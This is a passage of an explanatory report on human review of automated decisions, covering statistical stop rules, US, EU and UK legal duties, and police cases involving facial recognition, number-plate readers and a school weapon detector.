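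If 0.5% of notices are normally wrong, an agency that requires a sample of 300 with no errors will hold 78% of its ordinary runs. The rule in the previous section, which holds a run after seven errors in 200, suits an agency that accepts a 1% error rate and wants to detect a sudden fault. The stricter rule is for an agency that wants proof of a low error rate before every release.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every error. If they notice only 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the true rate below about 1.7%, rather than 1%. Checkers therefore need more time and better evidence than ordinary reviewers, and their samples should include some planted errors to measure how many they catch.

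Separate samples from groups with unusual records are needed even when the main sample shows no errors. Suppose a run of 20,000 notices includes 40 people who were paid by two employers in the same week, and the software gets all 40 wrong. A random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none of them. These errors affect only 0.2% of the notices, so the run could pass a properly conducted test while everyone in the group is told they owe money they don't owe. Staff can check everyone in a group this small.

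A sample of notices also can't include people who should have received one but didn't. The EDPS recommends sampling different types of outcome, both positive and negative, so staff should draw a second sample from people who received no notice.

### A running stop rule for live systems

A live system has no finished batch to sample, so its operators need a rule that updates after every output. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score of the evidence that something has gone wrong.

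Say a police force expects 1% of its alerts to be false and wants to stop using the system if the share rises to 5%. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each false alert multiplies the score by 5, because a false alert is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%. Each correct alert multiplies it by 0.96, because a correct alert is slightly less likely (95% against 99%). The force never lets the score fall below 1, because a long run of correct alerts would otherwise hide a new fault. It stops using the system when the score reaches 20.

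| Event | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 80 correct alerts | 1 |
| A false alert | 5 |
| 20 correct alerts | 2.2 |
| A false alert | 11 |
| 15 correct alerts | 6 |
| A false alert | 30: stop |

Three false alerts in a run of 38 alerts are enough to stop the system here. If they had been 100 alerts apart, the score would have returned to 1 each time.

With these settings, a system whose false share really is 1% would stop needlessly about once every 1,100 alerts. If the share rose to 5%, the rule would stop the system after about 63 alerts on average, roughly three of them false. A limit above 20 would cause fewer needless stops but let a real fault continue for longer.

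63 alerts would take about six deployments at London's average of about ten alerts per deployment. The force should therefore keep the simpler trigger of two false alerts in one deployment, which reacts faster when someone has set up a camera badly. The running score is for detecting slower deterioration that would not show up in a single day.

The share of alerts that are false also depends on who walks past, so a police force that wants to detect a fault in the software can track false alerts per face scanned as well.

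Neither score can include errors that nobody discovers, so alerts that nobody checks should not lower the score as correct alerts do. An alert that an operator rightly rejects on screen must count as false, even though the human check worked and nobody was stopped. Otherwise, good reviewers will keep the machine's errors out of the score until they are too busy to catch them.

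## Legal duties to review before or after a decision takes effect

The law determines whether an organisation must have a person review its automated decisions, and whether that review may wait until after a decision has taken effect. American judges worked out the main arguments in disputes over benefit payments, long before agencies used machine learning.

### When a hearing must come first

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were due to lose them. The city gave recipients seven days' notice, and they could object in writing to a more senior official, but they could argue their case in person only after the payments had ended.

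The court held that this was too late. People who live on welfare may have no money for food or rent while they dispute the decision, and paying them later can't undo an eviction. The city therefore had to hold a hearing before stopping payments, at which recipients could speak, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official had to base the decision on the evidence heard and give reasons. Justice Hugo Black dissented, predicting that agencies that couldn't easily stop payments would investigate for longer before starting them, which would delay aid to new applicants.

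Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. Officials had consulted George Eldridge's doctors, told him they thought his disability had ended and invited a written reply before they stopped paying him. He could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. To decide whether that was enough, the court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake, including how long the person might wrongly go without the benefit
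- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The first factor corresponds to f, r and T in the model of expected harm, and the second to e and d. The third is the cost of review, which the model leaves out.

The court thought a later hearing was enough because people don't have to be poor to receive disability benefits, as they do for welfare. It also considered doctors' reports more reliable than evidence that depends on a witness's honesty, so a hearing beforehand would prevent fewer errors than in welfare cases. But people waited more than a year for the result of a later hearing, and Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture.

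The two sides also disagreed about how to measure the error rate, as police and researchers later did with false alerts. Officials reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed at the last stage, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The court didn't treat either figure as decisive.

In an emergency, a later hearing can be enough even when the loss is permanent. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago's inspectors could seize and destroy food they judged rotten in a cold store, and let the owner sue afterwards. Waiting for a hearing would have put the public at risk, and the owner could recover the value of any food that was sound.

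### How automation upsets the balance

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems weaken both notice and hearings. If a system keeps no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, the agency can't give the person reasons that they can dispute. Automation bias may also lead the official at the hearing to assume that the computer is right.

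Programmers can also change the law by mistake when they turn it into code. Citron reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007, which led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. If officials had changed the rules openly, they would normally have had to consult the public first.

She objects to how the *Mathews* test weighs costs and benefits. An expert might charge $50,000 to examine the code behind a decision that cost one claimant $500. A court that looks only at this claimant will reject the examination as too expensive. But if the same fault has cost 2,000 people $500 each, the examination could prevent or correct $1 million in losses.

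Part of this argument fits within *Mathews*, because the Supreme Court told judges to consider the general run of cases. But the judge has to know that the fault affects other cases too, and a single claimant will rarely have evidence of that. Citron therefore proposed that systems keep an audit trail for every decision and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Audit trails may reveal less about newer systems, because they are harder to read when a machine-learning model produces a score than when a system follows written rules.

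### The EU's line between live and later identification

The rulings in *Goldberg* and *Mathews* depend on how much a person may lose. The EU AI Act's rules on remote biometric identification depend instead on speed, and are stricter for "real-time" systems than for the "post" systems that police use afterwards.

As Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains, Article 5 generally bans law enforcement bodies from using real-time systems in publicly accessible places. There are three exceptions, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow:

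- a targeted search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying someone suspected of a serious offence on the Act's list, such as murder or rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Police can't rely on these exceptions until their country passes a law allowing it. They may then use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. A British-style deployment that scans a crowd for thousands of people on one watchlist would be hard to fit within these limits.

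Article 5(3), as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, also requires a judge or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35* page, this exception applies only when it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation beforehand. If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Deletion can't undo any questioning or arrest that has already taken place.

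The authorisation covers use of the system, not individual matches. A judge who allows police to look for a kidnapped child does not see the resulting alerts, so catching a wrong match still depends on the officers' own check. However, the Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

The Act classes later searches as high-risk but doesn't ban them. Police who run a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deadline applies to the request, as with the urgent live route, and the Act doesn't limit how long the authority may take to answer. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

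As an exception, police need no authorisation when they first try to identify a possible suspect, provided they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly related to the crime (*Article 26.10*, reproduced on the compliance website myctrl.tools). For example, a detective with a recording of an unknown robber could search for his name without asking a judge. Once she has a suspect, she would need authorisation to trace his movements through a week of station recordings.

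The exception is practical, since police often have no other leads at the start. But the first search is also the most likely to cast suspicion on a stranger who resembles the man in the recording. The human check of the match matters more to that stranger than the judge's authorisation.

### Two reviewers, from December 2027

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them may be the system's operator. The Act doesn't specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer. The experiments on labels suggest that seeing it could make the second check much weaker.

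The rule doesn't cover biometric checks that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with their own passport photograph. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for two separate checks in policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. Public bodies have most reason to identify people at a distance in these fields, so the rule's practical effect will depend heavily on national law.

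Some of these duties apply now, and others don't:

| In force since 2 February 2025 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| The ban on real-time identification by law enforcement, with its three exceptions | Verification of each match by two people |
| Authorisation in advance, or a request within 24 hours in urgent cases | Authorisation of later searches, with the 48-hour limit |
| The ban on adverse legal decisions based solely on a live match | The AI Act's ban on such decisions based solely on a later search |

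artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page gives the new date for most high-risk uses, including biometrics. The original date was August 2026. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications* reported the parliamentary vote for a delay that March. Until December 2027, police who carry out a lawful live search therefore need a judge's permission but not the AI Act's second reviewer. Later searches remain subject to data protection law, which has its own rules on automated decisions.

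### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

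Article 22 gives an organisation a choice about when to involve a person. The article doesn't apply if someone takes a meaningful part before the decision is made. Otherwise, the organisation must qualify for one of the exceptions and may have to provide a reviewer afterwards for anyone who asks.

The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The rapid sign-offs reported at Cigna would probably not meet this standard.

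A human decision at the end of the process may also come too late to count as human involvement. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

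The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could have been left without legal protection, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA didn't make the loan decision.

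The ruling brings the law closer to how staff use scores computed in bulk. An agency can't avoid Article 22 simply by having a clerk approve the final decision. But the court didn't define how heavily staff must rely on a score for the article to apply. To show that its staff decide for themselves, an organisation would need to know how often they catch wrong scores, as well as how often they agree with the scores.

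EU police forces work under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least the right to human intervention, but the article doesn't require that intervention to happen before the decision takes effect. The EU court has been stricter about airline passenger data and requires a person to review each match individually.

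A stop isn't solely automated if an officer really assesses the alert first. If officers stop everyone the system flags, a lawyer could use the reasoning in SCHUFA to argue that the alert is the decision. But the court was interpreting the GDPR, so the ruling doesn't settle how the directive applies to police alerts.

### British police decisions reconsidered afterwards

Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since relaxed it. Ashfords' *Key changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act* explains that organisations previously needed a contract, legal permission or consent to make solely automated decisions with significant effects. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change since 5 February 2026 as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

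The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made a similar change for the police and other law enforcement bodies by inserting sections 50A to 50D into the *Data Protection Act 2018*. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision has a significant adverse effect on someone, the organisation must normally tell them about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it.

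Decisions based even partly on sensitive data, including biometric identification data, are subject to a further restriction. A police force can't make a significant decision of this kind by machine alone unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved or the law requires or authorises the decision. So if software identified someone by their face and automatically imposed a penalty, the force would need legal authority for the automated decision as well as for the camera.

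A law enforcement body may also omit all four safeguards if it meets three conditions. The exemption must be necessary for a listed reason, such as protecting an investigation, public security, national security or other people's rights. The body must reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", and a person must be meaningfully involved in the reconsideration.

In an invented example, prison software bars a visitor because her phone number appears in an investigation into drug smuggling. Explaining the ban could warn the smugglers, so the prison turns her away on Saturday without telling her that software made the decision. On Monday, an officer discovers that the number used to belong to someone else and lifts the ban.

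One advantage of this arrangement over an appeal is that an officer must reconsider the decision even if the visitor doesn't complain. Under the old rules, the person received written notice and then had a month to ask for a new decision. But the officer must now find the mistake without the visitor's help, even though she could have explained it immediately. The exemption also has no fixed deadline, so it shortens T only if "reasonably practicable" means soon in practice, and it can't restore the missed visit.

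Ministers can also make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, declaring that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement. The Act's only specific instruction for judging this is to consider how far profiling determined the result. It doesn't set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to have information that the machine lacked.

### The promised facial recognition law

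No British statute deals specifically with police use of facial recognition. Forces rely on general policing powers, limited by data protection, human rights and equality law. The High Court dismissed a challenge to London's live facial recognition cameras in April 2026, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports.

In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government committed on 4 November 2026 to new legislation. The Home Office's accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), promises a law that would limit facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be. Independent testers would have to check systems for bias, and an independent watchdog would help develop a legal code of practice for the police.

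Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes the watchdog as having the power to pause deployments. The Home Office says only that, if a force failed to comply, the watchdog could in extreme cases take enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction. A badly configured camera could raise many false alerts while lawyers prepared the case, so a force would still need its own power to stop using it immediately.

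The announcement doesn't propose a minimum review window, a number of reviewers or a deadline for correcting mistakes. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded on 17 November. According to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*, he called the plan an important step but asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The framework is to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

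Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police breach them, and wants the government to stop expanding facial recognition until safeguards are in place. How far its objection to codes applies will depend on the answer to Webster's question. A duty in the Act would be harder for a police force to disregard, or for a later minister to remove, than guidance in a code.

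### Federal rules in the United States

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the current administrative rules on AI for American federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which updates rules from before the current government. It applies extra duties to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically take a system out of this category.

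The memorandum presumes that many uses, including identifying suspects, assessing immigration risks and deciding eligibility for benefits, are high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for the decision. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who didn't develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then train operators, monitor the results and provide suitable human oversight. Affected people must have access to a "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

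Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

The memorandum leaves other gaps. It doesn't create rights for the public, so someone who receives no review would have to rely on another law to challenge the decision. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover a federal system with faults like those in Colorado, although the constitutional right to due process would still apply. It also doesn't cover city and state police, who face local limits such as those in Detroit's settlement over a wrongful arrest.

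Later guidance gives a useful test of whether a reviewer makes a difference. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* describes an August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment. The office generally doesn't consider an AI summary a principal basis for a decision if an official reads the applicant's records and decides independently. If the official simply approves the output, the use is high-impact. Because the test depends on what the reviewer did, an agency would need good records to prove that officials had opened the files.

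The Department of Homeland Security, which polices immigration, goes further than M-25-21 by prohibiting arrests, searches and refusals of benefits based solely on AI outputs. But in September 2026 it allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its policy, including prohibitions. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that a waiver must still comply with the law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said the officer could lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. M-25-21 provides little protection against this because it requires oversight but doesn't ban arrests based solely on AI.

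### The duties compared

| Rule | Duty before effect | Duty after effect | Exemptions for the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| US due process | Notice and a chance to respond; a full hearing first if the *Mathews* factors require it | A full hearing, if there was none before | No general exemption, but officials may act first in an emergency |
| EU AI Act, live identification | Authorisation of each use; from December 2027, two people verify each match | In urgent cases, request authorisation within 24 hours; stop and delete if refused | Three exceptions to the ban; the law may waive the two-person check |
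| EU AI Act, later searches (from December 2027) | Two people verify each match before anyone acts on it | Request authorisation within 48 hours, if not beforehand; stop and delete if refused | No authorisation for the first identification of a suspect; the law may waive the two-person check |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful human involvement, unless an exception applies | Human intervention and a chance to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead |
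| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Meaningful human involvement, unless legislation authorises an automated decision | At least the right to human intervention | National or EU legislation can authorise automated decisions |
| UK Data Protection Act, sections 50A to 50D | For sensitive data, meaningful human involvement, explicit consent or legal authority | Information, a chance to comment and contest, and human intervention | All four safeguards can lapse for listed reasons if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable |
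| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing, an impact assessment and suitable human oversight | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | No general police exemption; waivers are possible, and national security systems are outside the rules |

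## Police alerts that lead to a stop within minutes

After a live police alert, officers may have only seconds or minutes to notice a mistake before they stop an innocent person. Most of the evidence on how they use that time comes from live facial recognition in London. Mistakes by number-plate readers and weapon detectors show what can happen when officers respond with force.

### From the watchlist to release or arrest

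The Metropolitan Police adopted its current policy in September 2024, and Holgate and Farbey describe it in their judgment on Thompson's case. There are seven steps from the watchlist to an arrest, and evidence of a mistake can end the process at any of them.

1. Staff build the watchlist. The force may use live cameras to police a small area with high or fast-rising crime, to look for missing people where they are likely to be, to protect critical infrastructure or a threatened public event, or to find a particular person whom intelligence places nearby. The purpose helps determine who goes on the list. A withdrawn warrant or a closed case should take a name off it.
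2. The software raises an alert. Until then, the operator's screen blurs the faces of passers-by. If the similarity score is below the threshold, nothing more happens.
3. Officers compare the two pictures, a step that Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* calls "adjudication". An engagement officer decides whether the match is viable, with the operator's support, and must consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused the alert. A clear difference between the faces should end the matter.
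4. The officers who will make the approach receive the message. They need to know why the person is on the list and how sure their colleagues are of the match. If anyone later finds a mistake, a cancellation has to reach every officer who received the alert.
5. An officer approaches. Height, build or apparent age may now rule the person out, since a face on a screen gives little idea of them.
6. Officers check the person's identity. They can ask for a name and documents, and compare the answers with the Police National Computer, a database of criminal records and wanted people. A reliable document in another name, or a missing tattoo that the record mentions, is good evidence of a false alert.
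7. Officers release or arrest the person. Even if they have found the right person, they should check that the warrant or other reason for arrest is still valid.

Between September 2024 and May 2025, the lists contained 15,537 people on average, and a typical deployment identified about nine of them. Staff must delete each list within 24 hours, which should prevent old entries from building up. However, records from 2023 and 2024 include lists of exactly the same size, and Holgate and Farbey accepted that the force may have used some lists more than once. A reused list could contain someone whose warrant a court has since withdrawn.

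### Why an alert is not a ground for arrest

Under the London policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain someone. According to Eurasia Review, Western Australia's police policy similarly gives officers no grounds to arrest anyone or use other police powers based on a live alert alone.

South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* describes a study in the journal *Data & Policy*, which concluded that even a correct alert doesn't amount to reasonable suspicion under British law, so a face match alone doesn't legally oblige the person to cooperate.

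Under the London policy, officers should generally approach anyone they still consider a match after the comparison. They therefore stop people to ask questions that those people may not have to answer. If someone refuses, officers need other evidence to hold them. The policy allows an arrest before further checks if the person is "non-compliant" and an officer honestly believes the arrest is necessary, but officers must then make the checks as soon as reasonably practicable. But an innocent person may refuse to answer because the police have misidentified them.

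Having a second person review the same photographs doesn't solve this problem because, as an article in Eurasia Review points out, that review isn't independent evidence. The article suggests asking what reliable evidence would remain if the algorithm's suggestion were removed from the file. In a live stop, that evidence might be a name, a fingerprint or a tattoo.

A correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest either. Western Australia's trial had 209 alerts and 79 arrests in its first three months, and in London in 2025 about 46% of alerts led to an arrest. Some people are on a list so that officers can check they are obeying a court order. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The force doesn't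 count the other 27 as false alerts, because the system had identified them correctly.

### What researchers saw in the early trials

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, followed the last six of the ten trials the force held between 2016 and 2019. They sat in the control rooms, talked to officers on the street and attended briefings before and after each deployment. Of the 46 matches, they judged 42 suitable for analysis.

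Officers rejected 16 of these matches on screen and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26. They lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 had been matched wrongly and eight correctly.

The officers' review did some good, since 36% of the matches that led to a stop proved correct, compared with 19% of all 42 matches. But nobody confirmed the identities of the people in the 16 matches that officers rejected. If all 16 were wrong, officers caught at most 16 of the 30 known or likely errors, or 53%. The catch rate would be lower if some of the rejected matches were correct, or if any of the four people who disappeared had been wrongly matched.

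Fussey and Murray found that officers compared the pictures inconsistently and presumed from the start that they should intervene. This presumption can make a review ineffective even when the reviewer has the power to reject an alert, because an officer who looks for a reason not to stop someone will stop more people than one who checks whether the pictures show the same person.

The watchlists caused other errors. Staff had to assemble each entry by hand from several databases, and some of the information was out of date. Occasionally, the software correctly matched someone listed for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then found that the person was wanted for a lesser offence and arrested them for that, though it would probably not have been serious enough to put them on the list.

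The researchers also noticed that someone avoiding the cameras could be declining to take part in a research trial, but a police officer might find the same behaviour suspicious. Because the force was running the trial and a police operation at the same time, members of the public couldn't opt out of the trial without risking police attention.

The force declined to respond to a draft of the study but attacked the findings after publication, as Police Professional reported. Part of the disagreement was about whether to calculate the error rate as a share of alerts or of all faces scanned. Nearly two in three stops were mistaken, which was the more relevant figure for the people stopped.

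### What happened after London's recent false alerts

Far fewer alerts are wrong now. The Metropolitan Police says that officers didn't stop four of the ten people falsely flagged between September 2024 and September 2025, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

| | Six trials, 2018–19 | September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 42 | 2,077 |
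| People wrongly stopped | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong stops per 100 alerts | 33 | 0.3 |

Most of this improvement must have come from the system raising fewer false alerts, not from the human check. The check's observed catch rate in the later period was at most 40%, no better than the best estimate for the trials, though both samples are small.

Figures given to the High Court cover a slightly different period, 1 January to 10 October 2025. There were 12 false alerts, and again all but four led to contact with the police. If these are the same four, officers approached both of the additional people.

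The five-minute figure comes from the force itself and doesn't include what officers said or did during that time. Being politely asked for a name is much less intrusive than being surrounded by officers for five minutes in front of colleagues. The figure also excludes stops before September 2024, at least one of which lasted much longer.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that works to keep young people away from violence. In February 2024, police stopped him after the software misidentified him as his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

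Officers doubted the match but continued the stop. According to Big Brother Watch, they held him for more than 20 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and inspected him for scars and tattoos, although he had shown them several identity documents. South West Londoner reports that the stop lasted 30 minutes. When he refused to give fingerprints, officers threatened to arrest him.

The accounts differ on what ended the stop. Holgate and Farbey say Thompson showed police a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, which allowed them to confirm his identity. They say officers stopped engaging with him after looking at the information about his brother on the Police National Computer. In Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, Thompson says his bank cards and passport weren't enough to convince the officers. Both accounts could be true if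 officers saw the documents early but didn't accept them until they had checked the database. No court has heard evidence to settle the question.

Officers might not accept a document at once because a wanted man could carry a relative's bank card, and a brother's documents might well show the same surname as the watchlist entry. But the officers had these reasons for doubt from the start, and they already had doubts. Quickly comparing Thompson's details with his brother's record could probably have ended the stop much earlier. His refusal to give fingerprints was not evidence of who he was.

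Thompson says the stop left him angry and distressed, and that he is scared of another mistaken match. The stop happened before the force raised its threshold to 0.64. His similarity score isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher threshold would have prevented the alert. Close relatives can look alike enough to score above any practical threshold, which is a good reason to tell officers when a wanted person has a brother or sister of similar age.

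### The settlement and the High Court judgment

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. The force had decided in March to review its policy, and in June it asked them to agree to pause the case during the review. They refused, but the court granted a pause in July. The force accepted that some of the old wording was unclear and could make its approach look more permissive than it intended. In December 2024, Thompson and Carlo withdrew their claims about the old policy in return for terms on legal costs and a payment to Thompson. The judgment doesn't state the amount of the payment.

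Because of this settlement, no court decided whether the stop was lawful. In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey ruled only on the new policy, and they hadn't seen the one in force when police stopped Thompson. They had to decide whether the new rules were "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. To pass this test, rules must be clear enough to stop officials from using their powers on a whim.

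The Court of Appeal had found in 2020 that South Wales Police failed the same test because its policy didn't make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras. Thompson and Carlo argued that the London policy still left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. The policy allows them in crime hotspots, which are areas 300 to 500 metres across in the top quarter of their policing district for crime or for growth in crime.

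A mathematical expert for the claimants, Martin Utley, first estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of London. He later reduced this to 62% by counting only roads and paths. The force replied that officers could physically put cameras in hotspots covering only 7.6% of the city. The judges refused to admit Utley's evidence because a large area doesn't show that officers choose locations arbitrarily. They held that the rules on people, places and purpose, together with a required proportionality assessment, set adequate limits.

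The judges also noted that the claimants hadn't proposed any specific safeguard that the policy lacked. Race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", so the judges couldn't accept that it made the policy unlawful. Nobody asked them to decide whether the cameras' effect on people's rights was proportionate. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

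The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the judgment confirmed that the force was right to use the technology. That goes further than the ruling, in which the judges said they weren't concerned with the technology's merits. They decided that the written rules were clear enough. Their decision doesn't show how well officers follow those rules after an alert. Thompson said he planned to appeal, with Big Brother Watch's support.

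### The force's case and the critics' case

The Metropolitan Police mainly argues that the cameras help officers find people they would otherwise struggle to locate. It counted 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and over a quarter of those were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the beginning of 2024. The force also cites polls in which about 80% to 85% of Londoners support the technology.

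Critics object to the scale of the scanning as well as to the mistakes. Big Brother Watch compares the cameras to identity checkpoints and wants the police to use them only in the most serious cases. London Assembly member Garbett (2026) says in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the force mainly uses the cameras to arrest people for theft, doesn't use them to find missing people and puts children on its watchlists. Garbett also argues that the police use the cameras disproportionately against Black Londoners.

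Carlo told the High Court that she stays away from the Notting Hill Carnival and chose not to attend a protest at the King's Coronation because of the cameras. This harm doesn't appear in any count of alerts. The judges in the South Wales case had considered the effect on each person who merely walks past the cameras negligible, and held that it didn't carry more weight just because it happened to many people.

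The arrest figures can't settle the argument because they don't show how many of those people the police would have found anyway, or what the same officers could have achieved with other work. Garbett told South West Londoner that the force needs a full evaluation of harms and costs as well as a count of its results. But the objection that most arrests are for theft doesn't make finding a violent suspect less valuable. A force could answer both points by publishing, for each reason people are on the list, how many it stopped, how many it arrested and how long it had been looking for them.

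A shorter list of serious suspects would also make each alert more useful to officers. They would know that the person might be dangerous, and they would get fewer false alerts. But the force would lose many of the arrests it now counts as successes.

### A misread number plate in San Francisco

Number-plate readers work in a similar way. A camera photographs a plate, software converts the image to letters and numbers, and the system raises an alert if the plate is on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. An officer can compare the plate with the alert character by character, which is not possible with a face.

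In March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's license plate. Green was driving a burgundy Lexus, but the misread number belonged to a stolen grey GMC truck. It was late at night and the picture was blurred, so the officers in the camera car couldn't use it to confirm the plate. They asked a dispatcher, who confirmed that the number belonged to a stolen truck but couldn't tell them whether the camera had read Green's plate correctly.

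A sergeant heard the radio messages and was soon behind Green's car. He didn't compare its plate with the number on the alert because he assumed his colleagues had. Officers stopped Green at gunpoint, ordered her to her knees and handcuffed her. They searched her and her car, found nothing, and discovered the mistake only when someone checked the right number. She said she had spent up to 20 minutes in handcuffs.

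In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned a lower court's ruling for the city, holding that a jury could find the stop unlawful and the force excessive. City policy required officers to verify an alert before stopping a car, but it wasn't clear whether the officers in the camera car or the officer making the stop had to verify it. The city later settled the case.

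Two simple checks could have prevented the stop. The sergeant could have read the plate in front of him, and anyone who heard the dispatcher could have noticed the mismatch between a Lexus and a GMC truck. Neither check required specialist skill or more than a few seconds.

### A weapon alert at a school in Maryland

In October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Omnilert software that searches camera images for guns mistook a crumpled crisp packet for a weapon and raised an alert. Armed police ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no gun.

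According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's safety staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert after confirming there was no weapon. Their decision was right, but police still responded because the principal hadn't realised the alert was cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police for support.

Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the process had worked as intended, and the school superintendent defended the system in similar terms. That is a fair description of the software and its reviewers, since the company designed the product to send uncertain pictures to a human. But the process as a whole did not work as intended, because the review was meant to keep armed police away from a pupil who had no gun, and a school that measured only its reviewers' accuracy would still record this case as a success.

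### Which step failed

| Case | The machine's mistake | Evidence that could have ended it | Where the human check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
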